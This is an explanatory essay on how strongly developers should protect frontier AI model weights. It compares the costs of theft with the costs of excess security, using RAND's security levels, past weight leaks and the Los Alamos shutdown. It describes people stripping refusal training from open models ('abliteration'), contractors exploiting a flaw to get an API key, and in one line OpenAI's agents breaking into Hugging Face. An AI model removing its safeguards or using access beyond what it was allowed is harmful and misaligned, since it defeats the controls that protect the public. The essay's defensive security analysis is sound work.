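# The unequal costs of over-securing and under-securing frontier AI model weights

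## The decision and the two ways to get it wrong

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, usually many billions, that store what it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission. Companies that build frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable of their time, therefore have to decide how strongly to guard the weights. They have to decide early, because a thief can take the weights before anyone has finished finding out what the model can do.

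A developer can guard a dangerous model too lightly and lose it to a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service. It can also guard a harmless model too heavily, which slows research, costs money and drives staff to leave. People in AI security often argue that these losses are unequal, and that a developer in doubt should choose strong protection because it can relax excess security later but can't undo a theft.

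### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research nonprofit RAND that supplies much of the field's vocabulary, singles out the weights because producing them takes expensive data, research and computing power. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids these costs and, by RAND's count, needs only two other things to use the model. One is the computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) for models of that time. The other is the architecture, the fixed design into which the weights fit. Developers find the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the stolen file.

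The need for computing power is still some obstacle. Large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes, and legal measures such as take-down requests are more effective there. This would hardly hinder a state with its own data centres.

Theft also strips away the safeguards. Customers normally reach a frontier model through an application programming interface (API), which sends their requests through the developer's servers, so the developer can filter requests, keep logs and cut people off. A thief who has the weights can run the model without these controls. The model will still have been trained to refuse harmful requests, but Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, that a thief can remove that training. A follow-up RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and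 colleagues (2026), *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, describes a stolen weight file as "immediate, deployable capability".

The defender's one advantage is the size of the weights. Frontier models take up terabytes, and RAND expects this to make copying easier to notice or prevent. If the only line out of the storage system carries one megabyte a second, a single terabyte takes more than eleven days to copy out. Few people need the raw file, because most work requires only the model's outputs, so a developer can keep the weights on a few servers and let staff access them through software that resists copying.

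Algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train, are harder to secure than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some fit into a few sentences. Participants in their workshop thought that even the attention mechanism, which today's language models rely on, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. This limits what even the strongest weight security can achieve, because a rival with the ideas, chips and engineers can train its own model.

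### RAND's scale

RAND based its scale on attackers' capabilities. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies, six government national-security staff and six people from the information-security industry. They sorted hacking operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Security levels SL1 to SL5 describe the protection a system needs against the category with the same number. The sizes below follow the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

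| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of one operation | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Copy-resistant interfaces, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
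| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

No level guarantees that a system will thwart its attackers. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart them, or most of them. The wording for SL5 is weaker, in that one could plausibly claim the system thwarts most of its attackers.

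To decide which measures belong at which security level, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights, in nine categories. They range from outdated software and exposed passwords to bribery, wiretaps, tampered equipment and military takeover. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported uses that are not publicly documented. The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each category of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND generally assigned a countermeasure to the lowest level at which the vector scored above 1 for the corresponding attackers. Eight vectors scored 1 for everyone up to OC3 and higher for state attackers, so a developer needs defences against them only from SL4 upwards. Strong defences in one area do not make up for weak ones in another,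 because even excellent software does not protect against a bribed engineer.

These scores are less certain than they look. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and RAND calls the results a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, disagreed over details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted on limiting access to the weights to a number of people in the low tens, which others called unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. The experts argued most about the measures that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture.

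The decision depends on that dispute. If SL3 is enough against everyone, any spending beyond SL3 is wasted. If nothing stops an OC5 operation, SL5 adds little protection against the attackers RAND designed it to stop, and a developer with a sufficiently dangerous model cannot make it safe from them, however much it spends.

### Where developers stand

There is little public evidence of which security level the leading companies have reached. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on reaching SL5, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have begun on parts of SL4 and that some were much lower. She said this was her own assessment and that nobody had stated it publicly. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from the first half of 2026, puts the companies at a level "broadly equivalent" to SL3 but gives no source. It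 does name two SL4-type measures from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic lets only approved programs run, and it limits outgoing bandwidth, though it enforces that limit in the network and SL4 calls for enforcing it in hardware.

The best available estimate is roughly SL3 with some additions, based on the word of two informed observers. The companies' published safety policies are of little help in checking it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' policies, found commitments so vague that readers struggle to tell whether a company has kept them.

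A lapse at Anthropic illustrates how ordinary security failures can be. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 the company learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route had been open for several weeks. By Anthropic's account, nobody took any weights, and the company closed the route the day it found out. It could do so because the model was still on its own servers, whereas it could not have cut off access to a stolen copy of the weights.

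SL5 is still at the design stage. RAND judged it "currently not possible" in 2024, and the Institute for Security and Technology's undated web page for the group Thiergart co-leads, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, also puts current best practice short of it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed an architecture in August 2026 for SL5 facilities that would run trained models. For a model in training now, "high security" probably means moving from about SL3 towards SL4.

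### Choosing before knowing

Model weights need some level of protection before testing is finished, although a developer would ideally test a model first and then decide how to protect it. Training produces a series of saved copies of the weights, and a late copy may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Testing then takes more time. RAND treats training and research as environments that need protection in their own right, and it mentions that developers might apply security measures "by default" to potentially risky models that nobody has yet assessed.

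Some models may never get a full assessment. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that companies keep internal variants, such as copies of a public model with the safeguards removed for research, and that these can escape evaluation altogether. Anthropic, however, told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory models it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

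A clean test result can also become outdated. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that techniques applied after the main training can greatly improve a model's abilities at low cost. A thief who keeps the stolen weights for two years can use techniques that did not exist when the developer tested the model.

The developer is thus choosing a level of security against a fact it does not yet have. Reduced to two options and two states of the world, the choice looks like this:

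| | The model proves dangerous | The model proves harmless |
|---|---|---|
| High security | Protection fits the need, though a theft remains possible | Over-securing: the developer pays for protection that the model did not require |
| Low security | Under-securing: a capable thief can take the weights and use them | Protection fits the need, and the developer has saved time and money |

Both errors are defined by how things turn out. A developer can reason well, choose high security and still have over-secured if the model turns out to be harmless. Real cases also come in degrees. A company at SL3 whose model needs SL4 is under-securing, however much it has spent. Even a harmless model can be worth stealing. Its owner has a commercial reason to protect a training run that cost tens of millions of dollars, so part of the security spending in the over-securing cell pays for itself.

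The costs of over-securing are also easier for the developer to see. It pays them every working day, whether or not anyone attacks, whereas under-securing costs it nothing until someone steals the weights, and even then it may not find out about the theft. A company that bases its decisions on the costs it can see will tend towards too little security.

### The asymmetry claim

The argument for strong security by default runs as follows. While a developer does not know whether a model is dangerous, it should protect the weights as if the model were, and lower the protection once tests give it good reason. If it starts high and the model proves harmless, it has lost some months of convenience. If it starts low and the model proves dangerous, it may have lost control of the model for good. This reasoning rests on three premises:

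- Theft cannot be undone.
- Excess security can be undone.
- Waiting brings information about what the model can do.

The permanence of theft is the best established of these. A stolen file can be copied again, and its developer cannot recall the copies. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The first was a Meta language model in 2023, and the less clear case was a Mistral model that leaked by early 2024. The harm may not last as long as the copies, since freely available models may catch up with the stolen one.

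A developer can undo excess security when it consists of rules and permissions. It can give more people access, or drop the requirement for a second signature, in an afternoon. But it cannot then recover a lost half-year lead over a competitor or rehire everyone who left. Some of the heavier measures also go far beyond rules. SL5 would mean rethinking how companies build data centres, and Thiergart said that the extreme compartmentalisation usual in secret government work would bring the AI industry "prohibitive productivity costs".

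The freedom to relax security is useful only if the developer has information that justifies relaxing it. The developer benefits only if someone runs the tests and management acts on a reassuring result. A model variant that nobody evaluates stays at its default security level indefinitely, whether that level is too high or too low.

People who accept all three premises can still disagree about what follows from them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls for a stronger default now for internal models that pose more risk than a company's best public one, with a minimum level of security that would withstand OC4 attackers. The Institute for Security and Technology asks for less, as its task force aims to give American developers the option of adopting SL5 at short notice. A developer could accept that theft is irreversible and still settle for being ready to strengthen its security, provided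 it can do so before a dangerous model exists.

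## Estimating what a theft would cost and how long the harm lasts

A thief who copies a model's weights has them for good, but they give little advantage once anyone can download an equally capable model for free. To estimate the harm from a theft, a developer has to judge how long the copy will stay better than the free alternatives and how much harm it will do in that time.

The permanence itself is hard to dispute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the option of withdrawing the model. A theft may differ because an intelligence service might keep a single copy and could in principle delete it, but the developer could not check that it had.

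### What followed two leaks

The two leaks that RAND counted show how little a developer can do after a leak. In early 2023, Meta was giving its language model LLaMA to approved researchers and government organisations when someone posted it on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Fortune (2023) reported that anyone could download and alter the model, and repeated a description of the leak as the first of its kind from a major technology firm. Meta said it would keep its open research practices. Within a year it released a successor, Llama 2, for download, after which the leaked weights gave people little they could not get legally.

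VentureBeat recounts that the second leak began around 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" put a model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. The Decoder reported that in most early tests the model matched or beat the best open model from the French company Mistral, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that the leaked model was his company's. In a post that Dataconomy (2024) reproduces, he said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. He did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files. According to Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* (2024), he left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution".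 A watermark can help trace a leak, but it did not stop anyone from running this model.

In both cases the developer had already given outsiders the weights, and in the Mistral case one of those outsiders leaked them. The leaks are weak evidence of how much harm a theft would do, because the models were far less capable than current ones, both companies were used to giving models away, and both leaks were public from the first day, unlike a secret theft by a state.

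### Four kinds of loss

The loss from a theft has four parts: misuse of the model without safeguards, a rival's gain, the spread of the weights to other people, and the developer's lost investment. The size of each depends on who steals the weights.

| | A state that guards its copy | A criminal group that sells copies |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse without safeguards | Spying and sabotage against chosen targets | Fraud, extortion and break-ins by every buyer |
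| A rival's gain | Large, if the state has data centres and engineers | Small for the group, large if a rival developer buys |
| Onward spread | Little, as long as the copy stays secret | The main source of harm |
| Lost investment | Small, unless the state helps its own companies compete | Grows as more people use copies instead of paying |

When estimating the harm from misuse, a developer should assume that the stolen model will refuse nothing. People routinely remove trained refusals from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using a technique called "abliteration". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models listed under that word on Hugging Face. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

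Tests with the safeguards switched off therefore give some idea of what a stolen model could do. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with defences typical of a well-run firm and without deliberately including a route for attackers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the target part of the network in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which needed about 15 hours.

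AISI cautioned that the test network was small and had no security staff to respond to the intrusion. AISI had also turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But AISI thought that larger budgets or a human steering the model could improve the results. The test supports a high estimate of what a stolen frontier model could do to a poorly defended company, but it is much weaker evidence about a bank with a round-the-clock security team.

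An estimate should also leave out whatever attackers could do without the theft. *Open-weight models*, a page listing the research organisation Epoch AI's work on the subject, includes an October 2026 study of GLM-5.3, a free model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Anyone can do this with a legal download, so the estimate should exclude such attacks and count only the harm that the stolen model makes possible beyond what the best free model already allows.

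A rival gains a finished model without having paid for the research behind it. It can run the model, adapt it and sometimes learn from it, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. If the stolen weights spread further, the other losses multiply. This can happen against the thief's wishes, because a stolen copy is only as secure as the thief's computers.

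A developer whose model is stolen loses the advantage of being the only one with the model, including some or all of its lead over competitors. It still has the model and can keep selling access to it, so counting the full cost of training would overstate its loss. Part of the loss is revenue that goes to a rival instead. A developer estimating its own losses should count that revenue, but an estimate of the cost to society should leave it out, because the rival gains what the developer loses.

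### A formula for the added harm

The parts of the loss that fade can be put together with the parts that do not:

**added harm ≈ harm per month × months until an equal model is freely available + permanent harm**

"Harm per month" is the extra damage the stolen copy does compared with what would have happened if nobody had stolen it. "Permanent harm" is damage that remains after the thief loses the advantage. Deaths are the clearest example, and stolen information is another. Chinese hackers took millions of security-clearance applications from the US government's personnel office, and later security improvements could not undo what they had learned from those files.

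Suppose that a stolen model does 50 units of harm a month, in whatever unit the developer uses, until a free model catches up, and that it does no permanent harm. If a free model catches up after 4 months, the theft does 50 × 4 = 200 units of harm. If that takes 12 months, the theft does 50 × 12 = 600 units, three times as much. Neither the thief nor the developer controls how long the free model takes to catch up.

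The lag matters less when some of the harm is permanent. If the thief also does 1,000 units of irreparable damage, the totals become 1,200 and 1,600, so tripling the lag adds only a third. A developer that mainly fears a surge in fraud should therefore care a great deal about how fast free models improve, but one that fears a biological attack has much less reason to, because a single successful attack in the first month could do more harm than everything that follows.

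The formula leaves several things out:

- **Timing of the theft.** Published lag figures run from the release of a closed model to the release of an equal open one. If someone steals the weights two months before release, a 4-month lag gives the thief 6 months, and the harm is 300 units instead of 200.
- **A shrinking advantage.** Free models get closer every few weeks. If the harm starts at 50 units a month and falls steadily to zero over the lag, the totals are about half as large, 100 and 300.
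- **Improvements by the thief.** A thief who upgrades the stolen model keeps it ahead for longer.
- **What the thief builds with it.** A state could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research and still be ahead after the original copy has become ordinary.

Once an equally capable model is freely available, everyone who wanted to misuse the stolen one can misuse the free one instead. The theft then adds no further harm, although total harm may well rise.

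### How long free models take to catch up

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. It compared them on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open model then available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated the index many times from resampled data and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations. This is a generous test, and when Epoch required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months, which would raise the first example above from 200 units to 300.

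Epoch gives two reasons why even this estimate may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on benchmarks with private questions, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, and the comparison can't include models without public scores. This second problem is especially important for estimating the harm from theft, since an unreleased model is one of the things a thief would most want.

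AISI reported in July 2026 that open models lagged the best closed models in cyberattacks by four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI regards the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It may also have slightly underestimated the open models because it had not tuned its set-up to get the most out of them. AISI warned against applying the result to other abilities, so a developer can't use it to estimate how soon an open model will match a closed one in biology.

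Two other estimates fall within AISI's range. Epoch put the cyber lag at six to seven months in October 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models on 291 tasks and estimated a lag of 5.7 months.

All these figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have now, but a developer choosing its security needs to know when open models will match its current model. AISI said that its result did not predict whether open models would reproduce the large jumps it saw in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out.

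By the summer of 2026, open models had become useful for attacking weak targets but could not do the hardest work. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with its American counterpart CAISI, covered the strongest open-weight model they had tested, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test measured how far a model could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the target machine, while the most capable closed models reached it on 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3 did complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

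The 12-month case has a precedent. The blog post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found, on its own coding benchmark, that open models needed more than a year to match GPT-4. But the first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. The lag seems to depend on the kind of advance a closed model makes, and a developer with an unusually large advance should not plan on the average lag.

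It also depends on companies continuing to publish their weights. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. If governments restricted them anyway, or developers held back models with dangerous abilities, free equivalents of a stolen model could take years to appear, and the monthly harm would keep adding up. Tighter control of open models would therefore make each theft more harmful, even if it made the world safer overall.

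A free copy is also of little use to someone who cannot run it. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. A criminal group selling stolen frontier weights would at first find buyers mainly among people with access to much larger machines, so harm from individuals could start slowly.

On this evidence, four to seven months is a reasonable range for the lag with an ordinary frontier model, and the calculation should include twelve months as a serious possibility. The harm per month is much less certain, and no test described here measures it. A tenfold error in it would matter more than the difference between a four-month lag and a twelve-month one.

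### Whether a thief needs the weights

Some people doubt that protecting weights achieves much when a rival can get the same abilities in other ways, such as distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Distillation requires only access to the product. If it gave a perfect copy, stealing the weights would give the rival almost nothing more.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay on whether AI companies can protect anything from determined states, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that people sometimes overstate what distillation can do. He had not seen anyone prove that DeepSeek built R1 partly from the outputs of OpenAI's o1, but even if it did, R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. He expects that in some cases distillation will not be enough and an attacker will still want the actual weights.

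The results for Kimi K3 fit his view but do not prove it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation explains the gap. This is plausible because a developer can filter its public service's outputs, and it filters dangerous answers most heavily, so someone training on those outputs would see little of the behaviour that makes the model dangerous. The developer can also limit or ban customers who seem to be collecting outputs in bulk, but it has no such control over stolen weights.

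A rival can also steal or overhear the methods behind a model and train its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe stolen methods as in some respects more valuable than any single model, because a rival can reuse them across generations of models. They cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that obtained several years of such improvements at once would gain a great deal.

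A thief who stole a training recipe would still need chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that analysts put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. They point out that the $5.6 million the company reported spending on the final training run of its V3 model, often taken as proof that good ideas can replace money, excluded earlier research and experiments. A criminal group with a stolen recipe and no data centre could do little except sell the recipe. If the same group stole weights, it could rent computers and start using the model the same week.

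Brundage accepts that companies can't protect most of their algorithmic secrets at a tolerable cost, but he still defends securing weights. He argues that ideas matter because they lead to better weights or better use of them, so it still matters who has the most capable weights.

His argument is convincing for theft by criminals but weaker for theft by a large state. A state with enough chips, leaked methods and access to the public product may be only months from building a similar model, so stopping it from stealing the weights delays it by only those months. In the formula, distillation and leaked methods reduce the harm per month, because the rival is already close, and they shorten the lag if they help someone publish an equal model sooner. They would remove the case for weight security only if the harm per month or the lag fell close to zero. The gap in hard cyber tasks suggests that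 neither has.

### Whether better security could make things worse

*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more radical objection, that theft can have good effects. It compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody could profit from training one, so few would pay to do it or have much reason to race. If nobody could steal any model, the first company or country to build a system as capable as a human could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to be first would be enormous. On this view, each step towards stronger security would make racing more attractive.

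The post contains strong evidence against this argument. Its author expects states to be able to steal models from the leading laboratories, which by the argument's logic should keep investors away, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. Investors either do not expect theft to destroy their returns or do not think much about it. In both cases, somewhat better security would change their behaviour less than the argument requires.

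The author also admits to ignoring misuse, and says the case for security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about it. When a criminal group or intelligence service secretly steals a model, the organisations it attacks do not get a copy, so defenders gain nothing from the theft. Open publication at least gives both sides the same tool. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on closed models had wrongly classified its work as an attack.

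The worry about domination is harder to answer. If one company or government could indefinitely hold a far more capable model than anyone else, a theft that gave a rival the same model might prevent an abuse of power. Whether this counts as a benefit depends on who the thief is and how much one trusts the developer. Someone who takes the possibility seriously should subtract that benefit from the estimated harm of a theft by a rival state. It barely lowers the estimate for theft by a criminal group, because the group's buyers would mostly use the model against people who had no part in the race.

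## Estimating what excess security costs and what can be recovered

A developer that guards a harmless model too heavily starts paying at once, and it will not get everything back when it relaxes. The loss adds up in much the same way as the harm from a theft:

**excess cost ≈ cost of setting up + cost per month × months until the developer relaxes + permanent loss**

Suppose the extra security costs 20 units to set up and 10 units for each month it stays in place, and does no permanent damage. If tests show after three months that the model doesn't need it, the developer has lost 20 + 3 × 10 = 50 units. If nobody tests the model for a year, the loss is 140 units. The developer controls how long this loss continues, whereas the harm from a theft lasts until someone else publishes an equally capable model.

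If a company adopts SL4 for a model that needed SL3, the estimate should count only the extra cost of SL4 over SL3. Some of that extra spending keeps its value, because equipment bought too early can protect a later model that does need SL4.

### Where the costs come from

| Cost | How security causes it | Can the developer recover it? | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower experiments | Researchers wait for approvals | Mostly, by doing the work later | Testimony |
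| Restricted access | Fewer people can run or study the model | Mostly, since access can return in a day | Testimony |
| Compartments | Teams cannot see each other's results | Partly, since people get used to not sharing | Testimony |
| Departures | Staff move to less restrictive employers | Partly, by hiring and training others | Testimony |
| Hardware and facilities | Encryption slows machines, and isolated sites cost money | Mostly, since money is replaceable | Measurements on single servers |
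| A lost lead | Delays add up until a rival overtakes | Possibly not | Argument |
| Late safety research | Safety staff cannot use the strongest models | Possibly not | Argument |

Waiting for approval slows short experiments the most. A researcher who runs one-day experiments back to back, and must wait a day for approval before each, completes half as many as they would without the wait. If each experiment takes nine days, the same wait means they complete only a tenth fewer. These are worst cases, because people find other work to do while they wait.

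Brundage thinks the main drawback of AI security is lost speed, ahead of the expense of staff and equipment. Restricting access to the weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute, and dividing knowledge into compartments leaves fewer people looking at each research problem. His essay, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, mentions a 50% slowdown only as an example of what no company could accept. He thinks most individual measures would slow work much less, but that adopting all of them at once would be "quite disruptive".

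He also warns that security measures can make companies lose staff. Annoyed researchers can join a nearby competitor or leave the country. Some traditional measures would also exclude people the companies cannot replace, because many important employees at American AI companies are not citizens and could not easily get a security clearance. Researchers who change employers take ideas with them, so a rule that protects the weights but drives ten researchers to a rival may leak more algorithmic insights than it protects.

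All this is testimony from an informed observer. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives no figure for the cost of the controls it describes at Anthropic. It recommends that companies ask their staff how stricter rules would change the work they want to do and where they would do it. No one appears to have published a measurement of how much any security measure has slowed research at a frontier developer, or a count of the people who left because of one.

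### The measured cost of encrypted computing

Hardware is the exception. Confidential computing uses chip features to keep data and weights encrypted or sealed off during use, so that even the machine's operator can't read them. Many experts consider it a basic part of weight security. Two groups measured its cost in 2026.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work on the same eight-chip server with confidential computing on and off. With it on, running a trained model lost about 1–3% of its speed with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software. Training on all eight chips lost 10–13%, entirely because the chips had to encrypt what they sent each other.

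The gap between good and standard software is large because the main processor sends the graphics chip a stream of small commands, and encryption adds about 12 millionths of a second to each. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, sending them one at a time made each step take 2.41 times as long as it did without protection. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the whole step and sent it as a single command, it took only 1.04 times as long.

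*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a larger performance loss on an older chip. Total output fell by about 15% for a small model and 17.5% for a somewhat larger one, and users waited 22–28% longer for the first word of an answer. The paper advises operators of similar machines to reserve 15–25% extra capacity. It does not identify the cause of the slowdown, so its figures may partly reflect software that had not been tuned for encryption.

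The lower figures come from employees of Confidential.ai, a company that probably has a commercial interest in reporting small losses. But they tested carefully. An early test had shown a 16% loss on a task where the true loss was 2%, so they restarted the machine before each later run. Neither group tested whether the protection would stop an attacker, and neither measured training across many servers, which is how companies build frontier models.

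If a 10–13% loss of speed carried over to a training run that would otherwise cost $100 million, the developer would have to spend about $11–15 million more on computing. That is a lot of money, but a frontier company can easily afford it and can switch the protection off for the next run.

In confidential mode, NVIDIA disables some of the tools that show where a program spends its time, because they could leak protected data. Engineers therefore have less information when they try to speed up a training run, and neither study estimates how many hours this wastes.

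### Los Alamos, 2004 to 2005

The only full records of what a heavy security reaction does to a research organisation come from outside AI. In July 2004 Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs and maintains American nuclear weapons, stopped most of its work after staff reported the loss of two classified computer disks that had never existed.

Staff reported the loss on 7 July, and a week later a laser partly blinded a student. Laboratory officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that employees had ignored procedures in both cases and then tried to cover this up. On 16 July the director, Peter Nanos, suspended all but critical work. According to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), he was also reacting to a longer-term rise in safety, security and environmental incidents, from 81 in fiscal year 2002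 to 98 in the past year.

Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004) recounts that by mid-August, news reports were blaming a mix-up over bar codes. The Spokesman-Review later quoted an Energy Department memo confirming that staff had entered bar codes for disks they expected to make but never made.

The stoppage continued anyway because it had become a review of the whole laboratory. Managers sorted 384 activities by risk, and each had to pass a check before it could resume. The 341 low-risk activities, such as office work and unclassified computing, had all resumed by 18 August, and the 25 moderately hazardous ones by mid-December. Most of the 18 most hazardous, which included work with nuclear materials and classified disks, resumed between October and February. SecurityInfoWatch's *Government Denies $14M Costs for Los Alamos Security Shutdown* (2005)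 describes a seven-month suspension in which many people returned to normal duties after the first month. The stoppage officially ended on 27 May 2005, more than ten months after it began.

#### What it cost

In February 2005 the laboratory put the cost at $119 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the government agency that oversees the laboratory, put it at $367 million at most. The final figures were $121 million and $370 million, or about 6% and 18% of a year's operating costs.

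The estimates differ mainly in how they treat people who had resumed only some of their work. GAO gives the example of a unit with labour costs of $10,000 a day that spends 40% of its time on low-risk work, 50% on moderate-risk work and 10% on high-risk work. The laboratory counted $6,000 a day as lost once the low-risk work resumed, and $1,000 once the moderate-risk work resumed too. NNSA counted the full $10,000 a day until all the work had resumed.

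GAO rejected both totals. The laboratory had left out most of its support costs, and including them would have raised its figure to about $155 million. NNSA knew that its own figure was too high. Neither figure included the later cost of delayed programmes. Nobody could work out the true cost, because the laboratory had not recorded how its staff spent their time. When NNSA asked it to reconstruct the hours for part of the period, the laboratory said this would take over 16,000 hours and probably give no better result. GAO records that NNSA told its contractors in March 2006 to track the actual costs of any future stoppage.

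Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low* (2004) put the cost of the stoppage at $4–5 million a day, but a laboratory spokesman said the focus on safety and security "didn't cost anything above normal operating costs". The government would have paid the salaries anyway, but it lost the work they normally paid for. Delays at an AI developer can be overlooked in the same way, since a researcher who waits two days for an approval adds nothing to the payroll. To avoid the laboratory's mistake of counting only extra spending, the developer could have staff log their waiting time from the first day of any new rule.

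#### What happened to the programmes

The nuclear weapons programmes were affected most because they depended on the hazardous facilities that stayed closed longest. One warhead refurbishment finished its final design review three months late. Sandia, another laboratory, could not build 300 planned weapon components at $75,000 each because it needed a part from Los Alamos. A project to design a plant for taking apart old weapons lost $14 million and up to 18 months on one demonstration.

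Managers at the laboratory and NNSA said that almost all programmes had nevertheless recovered by the end of September 2005. They had an interest in saying so, but GAO also checked the schedules with the Defense Department, the main customer. The weapons programmes changed only one major delivery date.

They caught up partly by using spare time in their schedules. Managers also obtained exceptions for urgent work, sent staff to other laboratories, dropped less important tests and left scientists less time to study results. GAO heard that unexpected test results would now be hard to handle without delays. No such results had appeared by then, so this added risk had not yet caused any harm.

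#### What happened to the staff

The evidence on staff is less clear. GAO was asked to examine costs, programmes and reimbursement, so it did not set out to count departures. Physics Today reported that the laboratory fired four people and punished eight others, and that morale was low. It also reported that outside scientists feared experts would leave early and young researchers would stay away.

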